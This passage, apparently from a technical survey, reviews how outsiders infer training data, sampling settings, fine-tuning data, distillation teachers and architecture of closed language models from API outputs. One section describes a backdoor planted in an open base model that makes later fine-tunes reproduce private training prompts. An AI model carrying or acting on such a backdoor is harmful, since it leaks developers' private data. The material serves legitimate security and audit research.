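Outsiders cannot inspect these models' training data, so they have to infer that a passage was in it from how long a stretch the model reproduces word for word. Suppose a model had not been trained on a passage but predicted each next word correctly half the time, which would be very good for original prose. Its chance of reproducing 100 words in a row would be 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Memorisation is a far more likely explanation, provided the system did not look up the passage while answering.

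As a check, the group tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cut-offs. None of the models could continue its opening. None could continue *The Duchess War* (2012) either, although that book is in Books3, a pirated collection that developers have used for training. Failure to recover a book therefore doesn't show whether the book was missing from the training data or the model trained on it without memorising it.

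Ahmed and colleagues limit their claim to the passages they recovered, except for the four books they recovered almost whole. A model could have learned a famous chapter from quotations on websites without its developer using the book. Even a whole book could have come from any of several copies, so recovering it does not show where the developer got it.

### Testing membership without a long match

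Models memorise most documents less fully than *Harry Potter*. Membership tests try to detect whether a text was in the training data by checking whether it is more predictable to the model than it would have been otherwise. Most of these tests need log-probabilities, but *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) estimates them from text alone.

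For each word in the document, the tester gives the model the preceding words and asks for the next one several times. The share of answers that match the real word estimates its probability. Ten samples often include no exact match, so similar words earn partial credit:

exp((s − 1) / 0.1)

Here s is the similarity between the two words, as measured by a separate language model, with 1 for identical words. Suppose the real word is "castle", and two of the ten answers are "fortress", with a similarity of 0.8. Each contributes e⁻², or 0.135. If the other answers are unrelated, the estimated probability is 2 × 0.135 / 10 = 0.027 instead of zero.

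The average logarithm of these probabilities, LL, measures how predictable the document is. On its own it is a poor test, because a simple text is predictable whether or not the model has seen it. Niu and colleagues therefore measure LL twice more, once with seven texts from the training data in front of the document and once with seven texts from outside it. The outside texts tend to make a document from the training data less predictable, and they have a smaller effect on other documents. The final score is

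(LL after outside texts − LL after training texts) / LL alone

If the three values for a document were −3.0, −1.8 and −2.0, in that order, the score would be 0.6. With −2.2, −2.1 and −2.0, it would be only 0.05, which suggests that the document was not in the data.

The group tested three commercial models on WikiMIA-25, a set of short passages, half of which are supposed to come from the training data. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passage from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing gives 50%.

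| Model | AUC | Training passages detected with 5% false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 91.0% | 67.3% | $267 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.2% | 36.5% | $78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.3% | 22.1% | $241 |

Testing each model took about 240,000 requests, because each of 7,898 words was requested ten times in each of three contexts. For GPT-5-Chat, this cost just over a dollar per passage.

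A positive result for one document is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. If ten of 1,000 tested documents were in GPT-5-Chat's training data, then at these rates the test would correctly flag about seven of the ten and wrongly flag about 50 of the others. Only 12% of the flagged documents would have been in the training data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figure would be 4%.

The tester also needs examples of texts that were and were not in the training data, which are hard to get for a closed model. On the open model Pythia-6.9B, the AUC was 84.8% with correct examples. Swapping three of the seven texts in each set lowered it to 48.7%, no better than guessing. Correctly labelled examples of code gave only 56.5%, because the test documents came from Wikipedia. Examples written by language models worked better, at 75.3%.

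The test may also be partly detecting a passage's date. In the original WikiMIA collection, the passages from outside the training data describe events that happened after the models were trained. If WikiMIA-25 works the same way, a model might find those passages less predictable simply because it does not know about recent events. The test would then do worse on old documents that the developer left out. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many membership tests did little better than chance on models whose developers had removed duplicate texts from the training data.

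### Traces of training order

Models also tend to memorise text from late in training slightly better than text from early in training. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* to test whether one model derives from another. They name the effect after the palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of earlier writing remain under the new text.

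Suppose a developer suspects that a company is secretly selling a fine-tuned copy of the developer's model. The developer has a record of the order in which the original model was trained on its examples. It measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each example, then calculates the rank correlation between these probabilities and the training order. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with the order, because the order doesn't depend on the text.

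The true correlation is tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With n examples and a correlation of ρ, the result is roughly ρ√n standard errors above zero. At a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 examples put the result one standard error above zero, and chance alone would put it at least that high about one time in six. A million examples put it ten above, which effectively rules out chance. Subtracting an unrelated model's log-probabilities removes much of the natural variation between texts, so the test needs only about a tenth as many queries.

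The group tested just over 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers published the training data and its order. For all but six, a correlation as strong as the one observed would occur by chance at most once in 100 million tries. The test can also work on a service that returns only text, even when each probability is estimated from a single sampled answer.

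The documentation for pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, says its developers trained it on deduplicated data. But the model's probabilities follow the order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. The model's outputs therefore revealed an error in the documentation, although the researchers already had both candidate orders to compare.

An outsider who doesn't have the training order cannot recover it this way. With a correlation of 0.01, an example's probability gives almost no information about when the model was trained on it, and even a few hundred examples have too many possible orders to check.

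The test also depends on random shuffling, so it is poorly suited to detecting a deliberate schedule. If a developer saved carefully edited text for the end of training, an unrelated model might also predict that text more easily, producing a correlation without any memory of the order. If the developer shuffled the data within each phase of training, the test remains valid for a single phase but can't show how the developer arranged the phases.

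### From a recovered passage to the rest of the data

Recovering a book from a model shows almost nothing about the book's share of the training data. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* has 80,000 words, or roughly 105,000 tokens. OLMo 2's pretraining data has about 4 trillion tokens, so one copy would make up less than three millionths of one percent, and a thousand copies would make up less than 0.003%. An outsider also can't estimate what share of the training data is books by counting how many they recover, because models memorise famous and frequently copied texts much more readily than ordinary ones.

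How much of a text a model recalls does not show how many copies were in the training data, because recall also depends on the model's size and on when the text appeared in training. A book that appeared ten times early in training might be as easy to recover as one that appeared twice near the end. A recalled passage may instead come from the developer's fine-tuning data rather than from pretraining.

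An outsider could try to calibrate recall on open models by counting the copies of a book in their published training data and measuring how much of the book the models reproduce. To apply the result to a closed model, they would need to know the model's size and when the book appeared in its training, and to separate the effect of memorisation from that of refusals.

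## Inferring fine-tuning choices and sampling settings from generated text

Sampling settings are the easiest hyperparameters to recover from a language model, because a simple formula links them to how often each token appears. In experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers recovered the temperature to within about 0.01. No such formula exists for fine-tuning. Most methods for inferring fine-tuning choices pick the best match from a list of candidates, such as five subject areas or ten possible teacher models, so they can't find the right answer if it isn't on the list. The main exception is an attack that recovered thousands of private fine-tuning prompts, but it worked only because the attacker had prepared the base model in advance.

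### Temperature and cut-offs from token counts

A company that builds a product, such as a story-writing tool, on someone else's language model chooses sampling settings that its customers may never see. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) showed how to recover these settings in *On the Risks of Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*. The attacker needs the model's probabilities for at least the two most likely next tokens, before any sampling settings apply. The attacker asks the product to continue the same prompt thousands of times and counts how often it returns each token.

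If p₁ and p₂ are the model's own probabilities for two tokens, and q₁ and q₂ are their shares of the product's answers, the temperature is

τ = ln(p₁ / p₂) / ln(q₁ / q₂)

The table shows the expected counts in 10,000 answers at two temperatures, for a model with only three tokens.

| Token | Model's own probability | Count at τ = 0.5 | Count at τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.665 | 8,668 | 5,065 |
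| Lyon | 0.245 | 1,173 | 3,072 |
| the | 0.090 | 159 | 1,863 |

The model assigns "Paris" 2.72 times the probability of "Lyon", and the logarithm of 2.72 is 1. In the first column of counts, "Paris" appears 7.39 times as often as "Lyon". The logarithm of 7.39 is 2, so the temperature is 1/2. In the second column, the ratio is 1.65 and its logarithm is 0.5, so the temperature is 2. Random variation in the counts would typically shift the first estimate by about 1.6%, or by 5% if the attacker collected only 1,000 answers. Naseh and colleagues likewise found that 1,000 queries were too few for GPT-2 and that 10,000 were enough.

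Many products also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to one. This doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining tokens, so the temperature formula still works.

To find k, the attacker counts how many different tokens ever appear after a prompt. This took 700 queries for k = 30 and 8,000 for k = 100. At a temperature of 0.8, which makes rare tokens rarer, it took 1,500 and 20,000 queries respectively.

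To find a nucleus threshold, the attacker divides the model's probability for a token by that token's share of the answers. Suppose the product in the example uses a temperature of 1 and never returns "the". The share of "Paris" rises from 0.665 to 0.731, and 0.665 / 0.731 = 0.91 is the combined probability of "Paris" and "Lyon". Any threshold from 0.665 up to 0.91 would keep these two tokens, so the attacker can't tell which the company chose. The range is usually much narrower in a real model, which spreads its probability over thousands of tokens. A top-k setting of 2 would give the same counts, but the attacker can rule it out by trying other prompts, because the number of tokens kept varies between prompts only with nucleus sampling.

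If the product gives the same answer every time, it isn't sampling. It may use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, or beam search, which develops several partial answers and returns the most probable one. To tell which, the attacker asks for one token, then two, and so on. Under greedy decoding, each answer begins with the previous one, while beam search can change earlier words. In one example, "Students opened their doors to the public" became "Students opened their doors for the first time" when researchers asked for another token.

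The method correctly identified the type of decoding in 100 simulated services with randomly chosen settings. On GPT-3, it estimated temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 as 0.596, 0.701 and 0.795. It was less precise when a service combined top-k and nucleus sampling, estimating a k of 40 as 35 and a nucleus threshold of 0.8 as 0.833.

All of these services used sampling methods on the group's list. If a company used a different method, the attacker would have to recognise that none of the listed ones fitted.

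### Cost in 2023 and access today

Naseh and colleagues estimated that the attack would cost $0.80, $1, $4 and $40 for the four versions of GPT-3. They assumed a worst case of 400,000 queries of five tokens each and multiplied the total number of tokens by OpenAI's prices at the time. They attacked only systems they had set up themselves.

These prices are out of date, and a limited search found no survey of which current services still allow the attack. Some services meet its main requirement, which is to return log-probabilities. OpenAI's API, for example, does so for some models. The attacker must also check that the service computes these values before applying the temperature, because otherwise the formula always gives 1.

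If a product uses an open model, the attacker can calculate the model's probabilities without the provider's help. The product may add a hidden prompt that changes these probabilities, but Naseh and colleagues found that the effect was small when they submitted a long text of the kind the product was designed to write. If the provider has fine-tuned the model, the original model's probabilities may be a poor estimate of the product's.

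The attack matters mainly for products whose owners have fixed the sampling settings, because customers who call an API directly often set the temperature themselves and so already know it.

### Comparing whole answers with known settings

In *Recovering manifold structure in LLM responses through a joint Euclidean mirror*, Baum, Acharyya and colleagues (2026) estimated temperature from the text of whole answers, without token probabilities. The two "tuning parameters" in their test on language models were the temperature and a percentage in the prompt, not fine-tuning settings.

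The group requested a two-sentence description of the statistician R. A. Fisher's work, with a specified weight on eugenics. They used nine weights from 10% to 90% and nine temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. They collected 100 answers for each of the 81 combinations and converted each answer into a vector with a text-embedding model, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

They then measured the Wasserstein distance between every two sets of answers. To compute it, one pairs each answer in one set with an answer in the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. For example, if each answer were a single number, the sets {2, 2} and {1, 3} would have the same average but a Wasserstein distance of 1. It can therefore detect a change in how varied the answers are, which is one of the main effects of temperature.

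Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, places the 81 sets as points on a map so that distances between points match the measured distances as closely as possible. The group then fills in the space between the points to create a continuous surface, the "joint Euclidean mirror". To estimate the unknown settings behind a new set of answers, they add the set to the map and find the nearest position on the surface.

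Temperature and weight varied in roughly perpendicular directions on a two-dimensional map, so the method could estimate them separately. The group tested this by hiding the settings of one set at a time and estimating them. The estimates rose with the true values but had noticeable bias and scatter.

The group also prove that the estimates approach the true values as the amount of data grows, provided that the map represents the distances exactly and each point on it corresponds to only one combination of settings. But the proof requires the number of answers per setting to grow faster than m^q, where m is the number of known settings and q is the length of the embedding vectors. With 81 known settings, m^q is already 531,441 at q = 3, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions. The evidence that the method works at practical sample sizes therefore comes from the experiment,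 which used 100 answers per setting.

In principle, an attacker could use the map to infer fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate or the number of training steps. The attacker would need many models fine-tuned from the target's base model with known values of those settings. Baum and colleagues did not test this.

### The subject of the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning a small model is cheap enough for researchers to create their own reference models, as Oh and colleagues did with digit classifiers. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) produced 36 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B on a $30 computing budget. Each version added a small LoRA adapter to the unchanged base model. Rane trained two versions on each of 18 public datasets in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. The training settings were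 the same for every version, except that one saw more data.

Each version answered 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." Rane summarised the answers by length, most common tokens and average embedding vector, then trained a simple classifier to predict the domain from these features. For each test, Rane held out both versions trained on one dataset, so the classifier had to recognise their domain from what it had learned on other datasets. Rane fixed this procedure before training any of the models.

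In an easier test, the classifier had to identify the exact dataset after seeing another version of the model trained on it. The table compares text with two kinds of access that an API doesn't normally provide.

| Access | Domain of an unseen dataset | 95% interval | Identity of a known dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter weights | 41.7% | 19.4–63.9% | 100% |
| Internal activations | 61.1% | 41.7–80.6% | 100% |
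| Generated text only | 63.9% | 41.7–86.1% | 94.4% |
| Guessing | 20.0% | – | 5.6% |

With text alone, the classifier identified the domain of 23 of the 36 versions. This is clearly better than guessing, but the interval is wide because the versions come from only 18 datasets, and two versions trained on the same dataset are not independent. The classifier most often confused code and mathematics, which accounted for 4 of the 13 errors.

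Rane had predicted that weights would reveal the most and text the least. The results came out in the opposite order, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. The summary of the weights also discarded much of their detail, so a more detailed summary might work well.

The two versions in the easier test had trained on the same sample of text. Rane later added a third version per dataset, trained on a newly drawn sample, and the classifier then identified the dataset 98.1% of the time. For most datasets, the new sample overlapped little with the old one, which suggests that the answers reflect a dataset's general character rather than its particular examples.

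Both tests choose from a list, so if the training data were legal contracts, the classifier would still answer with one of its five domains. An attacker would also need to know the base model and make reference versions of it. Rane used only one small model and five very different domains, so the results may not carry over to larger models or to finer distinctions, such as two branches of medicine.

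The experiment provides almost no information about other fine-tuning settings. In an extra test, Rane varied the adapter's rank, which controls its number of weights. For each of five datasets, the classifier gave the same prediction at ranks 8, 16 and 64. This consistency helps an attacker who wants to know the domain, but Rane did not try to infer the rank itself.

### Whether another model rewrote the training prompts

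Developers often use a language model to make training prompts clearer before fine-tuning. In *Refinement Provenance Inference*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether individual prompts had been refined this way. Their method, RePro, performed better than guessing but was not very accurate, and it needs much more than generated text.

To use RePro, an auditor must already know an example that the developer used for fine-tuning, including its reference answer. The auditor gives the target model the example's prompt and measures the probability of each token in the reference answer. The auditor also needs the logits of the most likely alternative tokens and a copy of the base model.

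The auditor fine-tunes the base model on a separate mixture of original and rewritten prompts. This produces a reference model, called a shadow model, for which the auditor knows the right answers. RePro summarises how well the shadow model predicts each reference answer, how often the correct token ranks near the top and how much fine-tuning has improved the predictions. RePro then trains a classifier on these features and applies it to the target model.

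The group fine-tuned six open models on mathematics and coding problems, with GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B rewriting half the prompts. RePro's AUC ranged from 62% to 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring how well the target model predicted the answer gave an AUC of 50% to 56%.

At a 1% false-alarm rate, RePro detected 13% to 22% of the rewritten prompts. With 500 rewritten and 500 original prompts, a 22% detection rate would mean 110 correct detections and five false alarms, and RePro would miss the other 390 rewritten prompts. The rates for coding are particularly uncertain because the benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so 1% of its original prompts is less than one prompt.

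RePro worked about as well when the shadow model's prompts came from a different rewriting model than the target's, so the auditor doesn't need to know which one the developer used. For the same reason, RePro can't identify the rewriting model. It decides only between "original" and "rewritten", and the auditor has to supply the example.

### Fine-tuning data recovered by the supplier of the base model

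*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who, unlike those described so far, has some influence over the target's training. The attacker adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a special instruction, to a base model and releases it for download. Another developer then fine-tunes the model on private data and offers it to the public. With ordinary black-box access, the attacker can use the backdoor to make the model reproduce prompts from that data.

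In a realistic test, the supplier recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning prompts word for word. This rose to 94.9% if the supplier knew the opening words in the private data. Neither figure measures what share of the output was genuine, which matters to a supplier who can't check it against the original data.

The group tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Adding a backdoor to the base model made a large difference. For the largest model and one of the two private datasets, the average score for similarity between the output and real prompts was 49.2 with the backdoor and 18.7 without it. The results therefore don't show that an outsider could recover as much from a model whose supplier hadn't added a backdoor.

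The attack also depends on how the private developer trains the model. During fine-tuning, the developer can compute the loss on both the prompt and the answer, or on the answer alone. Zhang and colleagues trace the leak to including the prompt in the loss, which teaches the model to reproduce prompts. Several open-source training tools do this by default, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL they examined. A developer who computed the loss only on answers would presumably be much less exposed. None of the defences the group tested, such as training for longer, stopped the attack without making the model noticeably less useful.

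Unlike the domain classifier and RePro, this attack recovers text the attacker did not already have. The attacker could then build a similar training set by having another model answer the recovered prompts. The attacker cannot learn the original answers or training settings, such as the learning rate, from the prompts alone.

### Identifying the teacher of a distilled model

In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's answers. This has caused disputes when companies suspected competitors of distilling their models. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (*Who Taught You That?*, 2025) tested whether a student's text reveals its teacher. They trained GPT-2 students on the output of five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

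Two obvious ways to identify a student's teacher failed. The students' answers were not reliably more similar to their own teacher's answers than to those of the other candidates. The group also expected a student's text to be unusually predictable to its teacher, but it often wasn't. For example, summaries by Gemma's own student were much less predictable to Gemma than those by some other students.

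Grammatical patterns worked better. The group labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four labels. "The old house stood", for example, follows the pattern determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They trained a classifier to recognise the five teachers from these patterns, then applied it to the students' text.

Across seven datasets of summaries, question answering and general instructions, the grammar-based classifier was right 51% to 71% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on sequences of up to four words was right 44% to 68% of the time. The grammar-based classifier's advantage was small on several datasets, and the word-sequence classifier did slightly better on general instructions. These figures come from the paper's main table, and its text gives slightly different ones for some datasets.

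The group assume that the true teacher is one of the five candidates. They did not test students with several teachers, and further fine-tuning might weaken the patterns.

### Comparing a student with an earlier version

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, identified teachers much more accurately by comparing the student with a version from before the suspected distillation. They collect answers from each candidate teacher, then measure how much better the student predicts them than the earlier version does. With ℓ for the average negative log-probability per token, where lower means a better prediction, the score is

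score = ℓ(earlier version) − ℓ(student)

This made-up example shows why the comparison helps.

| Source of the answers | ℓ, earlier version | ℓ, student | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Teacher B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The student predicts teacher B's answers better than teacher A's, perhaps because B writes simply. But its predictions of A's answers have improved far more, which makes A the more likely teacher.

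In controlled tests with four candidates, this method found the right teacher for all 19 students. Using the student's predictions alone almost always failed. The method also correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, from ten candidates, for seven publicly released models known to have learned from it.

The auditor needs the student's probability for every token in a text that another model wrote, which Rawat and colleagues describe as black-box access. An API that returns log-probabilities only for the tokens it generates does not provide this. The auditor also needs the same information from an earlier version of the student or a closely related model.

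The auditor also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When the group used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, the method failed on all seven released models. Some commercial reasoning models show only an answer or a summary of their reasoning, so the method may not work when they are the teachers. When the group gave the teacher a highly customised prompt during distillation, the method identified the teacher for only two of four students. Showing the candidate teachers examples of the student's style raised this to three.

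### When the true teacher may not be on the list

An auditor rarely knows that the teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap between the two highest scores could show whether the teacher was present. They removed the true teacher from the list in half of 76 controlled tests. A cut-off for this gap based on other students of the same teachers gave the right answer in 83% of cases. When the cut-off came only from students of other teachers, accuracy fell to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

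The gap varied greatly between teachers. A stricter version of the test, which required a statistically significant gap and the same top candidate on two sets of prompts, detected every student of the two reasoning models but only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a developer did not use a particular teacher.

A positive result doesn't show how much of the teacher's output the developer used. In one experiment, the correct teacher already ranked first after the student had trained on 32 examples. The student had trained on nothing else since the earlier version, so those examples might be undetectable in a larger mixture.

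The group also applied the method to QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family whose training history is uncertain. They compared it with a preview version released in November 2024, four months before the final model. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, ranked clearly first among the candidate teachers. This is consistent with QwQ's developers having trained it on DeepSeek-R1's answers after the preview. Rawat and colleagues call the finding preliminary because the developers may have used several teachers, and the candidates may have been trained on one another's output.

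## How query budget, output resolution and access limits change what leaks

The table compares the main cases. The errors for every case except the book come from tests on models whose true values were public, known to the researchers or confirmed by the developer. For the book, the researchers checked the output against the book's text.

| Property recovered | Output seen | Queries or tokens | Prior knowledge | Error | Closed production model tested? |
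|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser of a digit classifier (Oh and colleagues) | All ten probabilities | 100 queries | 5,000 reference models with the same training data | 28% wrong (guessing: 67%) | No |
| Regularisation strength (Wang and Gong) | Confidence values, used to find the weights | 200 queries | Training data and objective | Under 0.01% with exact weights | Only their own model on Amazon's service |
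| Losses of an image generator (Guo and colleagues) | One picture | 1 picture | About 100 labelled generators | 17% of labels wrong (marking all as unused: 19%) | No |
| Hidden width (Carlini and colleagues) | Five log-probabilities, with a logit bias | Up to 40 million queries | None | None | Yes, five |
| Hidden width (Ellis and colleagues) | One log-probability | About 400 billion tokens | None, but assumes a multiple of 128 | 23% | No |
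| Depth (Ellis and colleagues) | Response time | 10 million tokens | Width and timed reference models | About 53% above 3 billion parameters | No |
| Parameter count (Li) | Text | 1,400 questions | 93 open models | Within a factor of two for 72% of models | Yes, but their sizes are secret |
| Parameter count (Nikolić) | Text | 123,000 prompts | 19 dense open models | Within a factor of two for all 19 | Yes, but their sizes are secret |
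| Languages and sources in a tokenizer's data (Hayase and colleagues) | Merge list | None | Text samples for each category | 0.02 to 1.3 points with matching samples | Yes, but the shares are unconfirmed |
| Passages of a memorised book (Ahmed and colleagues) | Text | 31 to 480 requests | The book | Checked against the book | Yes, four |
| Temperature (Naseh and colleagues) | Sampled tokens | About 10,000 answers | The model's own probabilities | About 0.01 | GPT-3, in services they set up |
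| Subject of fine-tuning data (Rane) | Text | 200 prompts | Base model and reference fine-tunes | 36% wrong (guessing: 80%) | No |

The rows are not a ranking, because the attackers started with different knowledge and had different goals. Even attacks with the same goal can be hard to compare. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that only a small fraction of the attacks could be compared with one another.

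### Output resolution

The effect of each restriction is clearest for hidden width, which researchers have measured at several levels of output resolution. The next table estimates how many requests an attacker needs to find the width of a model with a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. The attacker needs about 4,096 logits for each of 4,096 prompts, or 16.8 million logits in all. For APIs with a logit bias, the estimates multiply this total by the number of queries per logit that Carlini and colleagues measured.

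| What the API offers | Requests to find the width |
|---|---|
| All logits | About 4,100 |
| Five log-probabilities and a logit bias | 4.2 million |
| One log-probability and a logit bias | 16.8 million |
| Text and a logit bias | 62 million |
| One log-probability, no logit bias | About 11 billion, for an estimate within 30% |
| Text only, no logit bias | At least 4 trillion |

The figure of 11 billion is for NightVision on OLMo-3 7B. The last figure is hypothetical, since no one in these cases has measured a width from text alone. An attacker could estimate a token's log-probability by counting how often it appears. The typical error after k appearances is about 1/√k, so an error of 0.01 requires 10,000 appearances. If all 100,000 tokens were equally likely, seeing each one that often would take a billion answers per prompt.

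The logit bias matters much more than the log-probabilities. An attacker who keeps the bias but loses all five log-probabilities needs about 15 times as many requests, compared with about 670 times as many for one who keeps one log-probability but loses the bias. Ellis and colleagues report a smaller ratio for this model, about 33, because they assume the older attack measures the whole vocabulary.

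They also say NightVision requires the weakest access to probabilities of any method that recovers width, but this overlooks text-only attacks that use a logit bias. A service that offered a logit bias without log-probabilities would be vulnerable to those attacks but not to NightVision.

Returning only the model's top answer hides fairly well which optimiser was used to train a digit classifier, but the loss of detail may hardly matter for other properties. It does not hide a memorised book at all, because the book appears in the output text itself. The facts and quotations used to estimate a model's size also appear in the text.

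The reasoning before an answer is another kind of detail, and Rawat and colleagues' method for identifying a model's teacher failed without it.

### Query budget

Extra queries help most when the main source of error is random sampling. In the earlier temperature example, collecting 10,000 answers instead of 1,000 reduced the typical error from 5% to 1.6%. Collecting 100,000 would reduce it to about 0.5%.

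Width has a threshold instead. With full logits, slightly more prompts than the width are enough, and further prompts add almost nothing. NightVision blurs this threshold but does not remove it. According to Ellis and colleagues, its total number of requests grows roughly as

V × D × ln D

where V is the vocabulary size and D is the number of prompts, which must exceed the width. If D rises in proportion to the width, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 multiplies the number of requests by about 2.2. None of their test models was wider than 4,096, so the attack on a wider commercial model could cost considerably more than their figures suggest.

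More queries help little when the calibration is biased. In Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size, the random choice of questions gives a typical error of about one percentage point, or 16% in the estimated size. Asking an unlimited number of similar questions would narrow the 90% band only from a factor of 3.2 to about 3.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models of the same size. Similarly, the parser for image generators predicted losses only slightly better from 500 pictures than from one.

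A carefully chosen query can replace many ordinary ones. In *Accountability and Forensics in the Era of Closed Language Models*, a lecture at the University of Southern California, Finlayson (2026) gives a simple way to estimate k in top-k sampling. If a model is repeatedly asked for a random letter and only gives a, c, f, k or z, then k is probably 5. If a prompt made 30 permitted tokens equally likely, an attacker would see all of them after about 120 answers on average. Naseh and colleagues needed 700 answers with ordinary text. The random Unicode prompts in NightVision and the optimised images for digit classifiers work on the same principle.

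Price limits some attacks far more than others. Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. At those prices, NightVision's median budget would cost about $4.4 million, while the tokens for Nikolić's test would cost roughly $100 or less. The NightVision figure only shows the scale, because Claude does not return the log-probabilities that NightVision needs.

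### What five providers expose in late 2026

Ellis and colleagues describe a typical commercial API as one that returns the log-probability of the chosen token and does not allow a logit bias. Documentation and user reports for five major providers do not fit this description well.

| Provider | Log-probabilities | Sampling controls | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Depends on the model, from none to 20 per position | Temperature and logit bias, but not for every model | Summary available |
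| Google | Yes for Gemini 2.5 Flash, no for Gemini 3 models | Unclear | Summary available |
| Anthropic | None | Only the default temperature on recent models, no logit bias | Summary available |
| Mistral | Listed in March 2026, current support unclear | Temperature and nucleus sampling, logit bias unclear | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Probably available, but unclear for each model | Temperature has no effect in thinking mode, logit bias unclear | Full text |

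OpenAI's models vary the most. OpenAI warns that support for API options differs between models, especially newer reasoning models. In the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user confirms that GPT-4.1 nano accepts a request for 20 log-probabilities per position. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* obtained the chosen token's log-probability from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. When they requested two or more alternatives, GPT-5.1 returned them, but GPT-5.2 and 5.4 gave a server error. According to a later post, a request for 20 now works on GPT-5.4 but still fails on GPT-5.4 mini. The restriction to a single log-probability may therefore have been partly a bug rather than a security policy.

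Models from GPT-5.1 onwards accept a temperature setting, but one user in the same thread suspects that the API may ignore it. NightVision needs a temperature of 2, so an attacker would have to check that the setting changes the answers.

Google has become more restrictive about log-probabilities. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* getting them from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. According to a reply on Google's forum, this is intentional and applies to all Gemini 3 models. Google does offer summaries of the models' reasoning, and in *Missing Gemini thought summaries* a user describes receiving them from Gemini 3 Pro.

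Anthropic shows the least of the five. Developers can use OpenAI's software with Claude, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, from Anthropic, says that requests for log-probabilities or a logit bias are ignored. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and the API lowers anything above 1 to 1. The nucleus threshold must be 0.99. Anthropic's own API can return a summary of Claude's thinking, but the compatibility option returns none of it.

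It is unclear whether Mistral's API returns log-probabilities. A copy of the API reference from March 2026 lists them for both the answer and the prompt, but a French version from June omits both from the corresponding list. Log-probabilities for the prompt would be especially useful to an auditor, who could submit any text and see how well the model predicted it. RePro and the test for a model's teacher both need them. OpenAI once offered them, but Carlini and colleagues note that the company removed the necessary combination of options in 2023.

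DeepSeek hides its reasoning least. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the API returns the full chain of thought alongside the answer, but silently ignores the temperature setting in thinking mode. According to the Chinese version of the guide, the flagship model, deepseek-v4-pro, also ignores the nucleus sampling threshold in this mode. Spring, a third-party programming framework, includes options for DeepSeek's log-probabilities, which suggests that the API supports them, though not necessarily for every model.

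The claim by Ellis and colleagues therefore holds for some OpenAI models at some times. Claude and Gemini 3 return less, so NightVision cannot measure their width. Some other models return more. Chauvin and colleagues had already found the same split in 2025.

Thinking is a further obstacle for NightVision, which treats all the answers to a prompt as draws from one distribution. When a model thinks first, each answer follows a different chain of thought and so comes from a different distribution. Thinking also delays the first visible token by an amount unrelated to prompt length, which would spoil the timing measurement. Anthropic says thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.1.

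If a service doesn't return log-probabilities but has predictable timing, an attacker can still use NightVision's timing formula to find the product of the model's depth and width, even when both are unknown. A product of 131,072 fits 32 layers of width 4,096 or 64 layers of width 2,048. With the layer proportions of Llama 3 8B, the layers contain about 7.0 billion parameters in the first case and 3.5 billion in the second.

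### Reference models that resemble the target

The attacks also depend on how closely the attacker's reference models resemble the target. This is much of the reason attackers can measure width exactly but can only roughly estimate most other properties. The rank of the logits follows from the structure of almost every language model, so an attacker can measure width without having seen a similar model. But no known equation links an optimiser to a model's answers, so an attacker has to learn the connection from other models and hope that it also holds for the target.

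The loss of accuracy on unfamiliar targets depends on what makes them unfamiliar. Kennen kept about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing when the targets were trained with an unfamiliar optimiser and batch size, but almost none when they were trained on a different kind of image.

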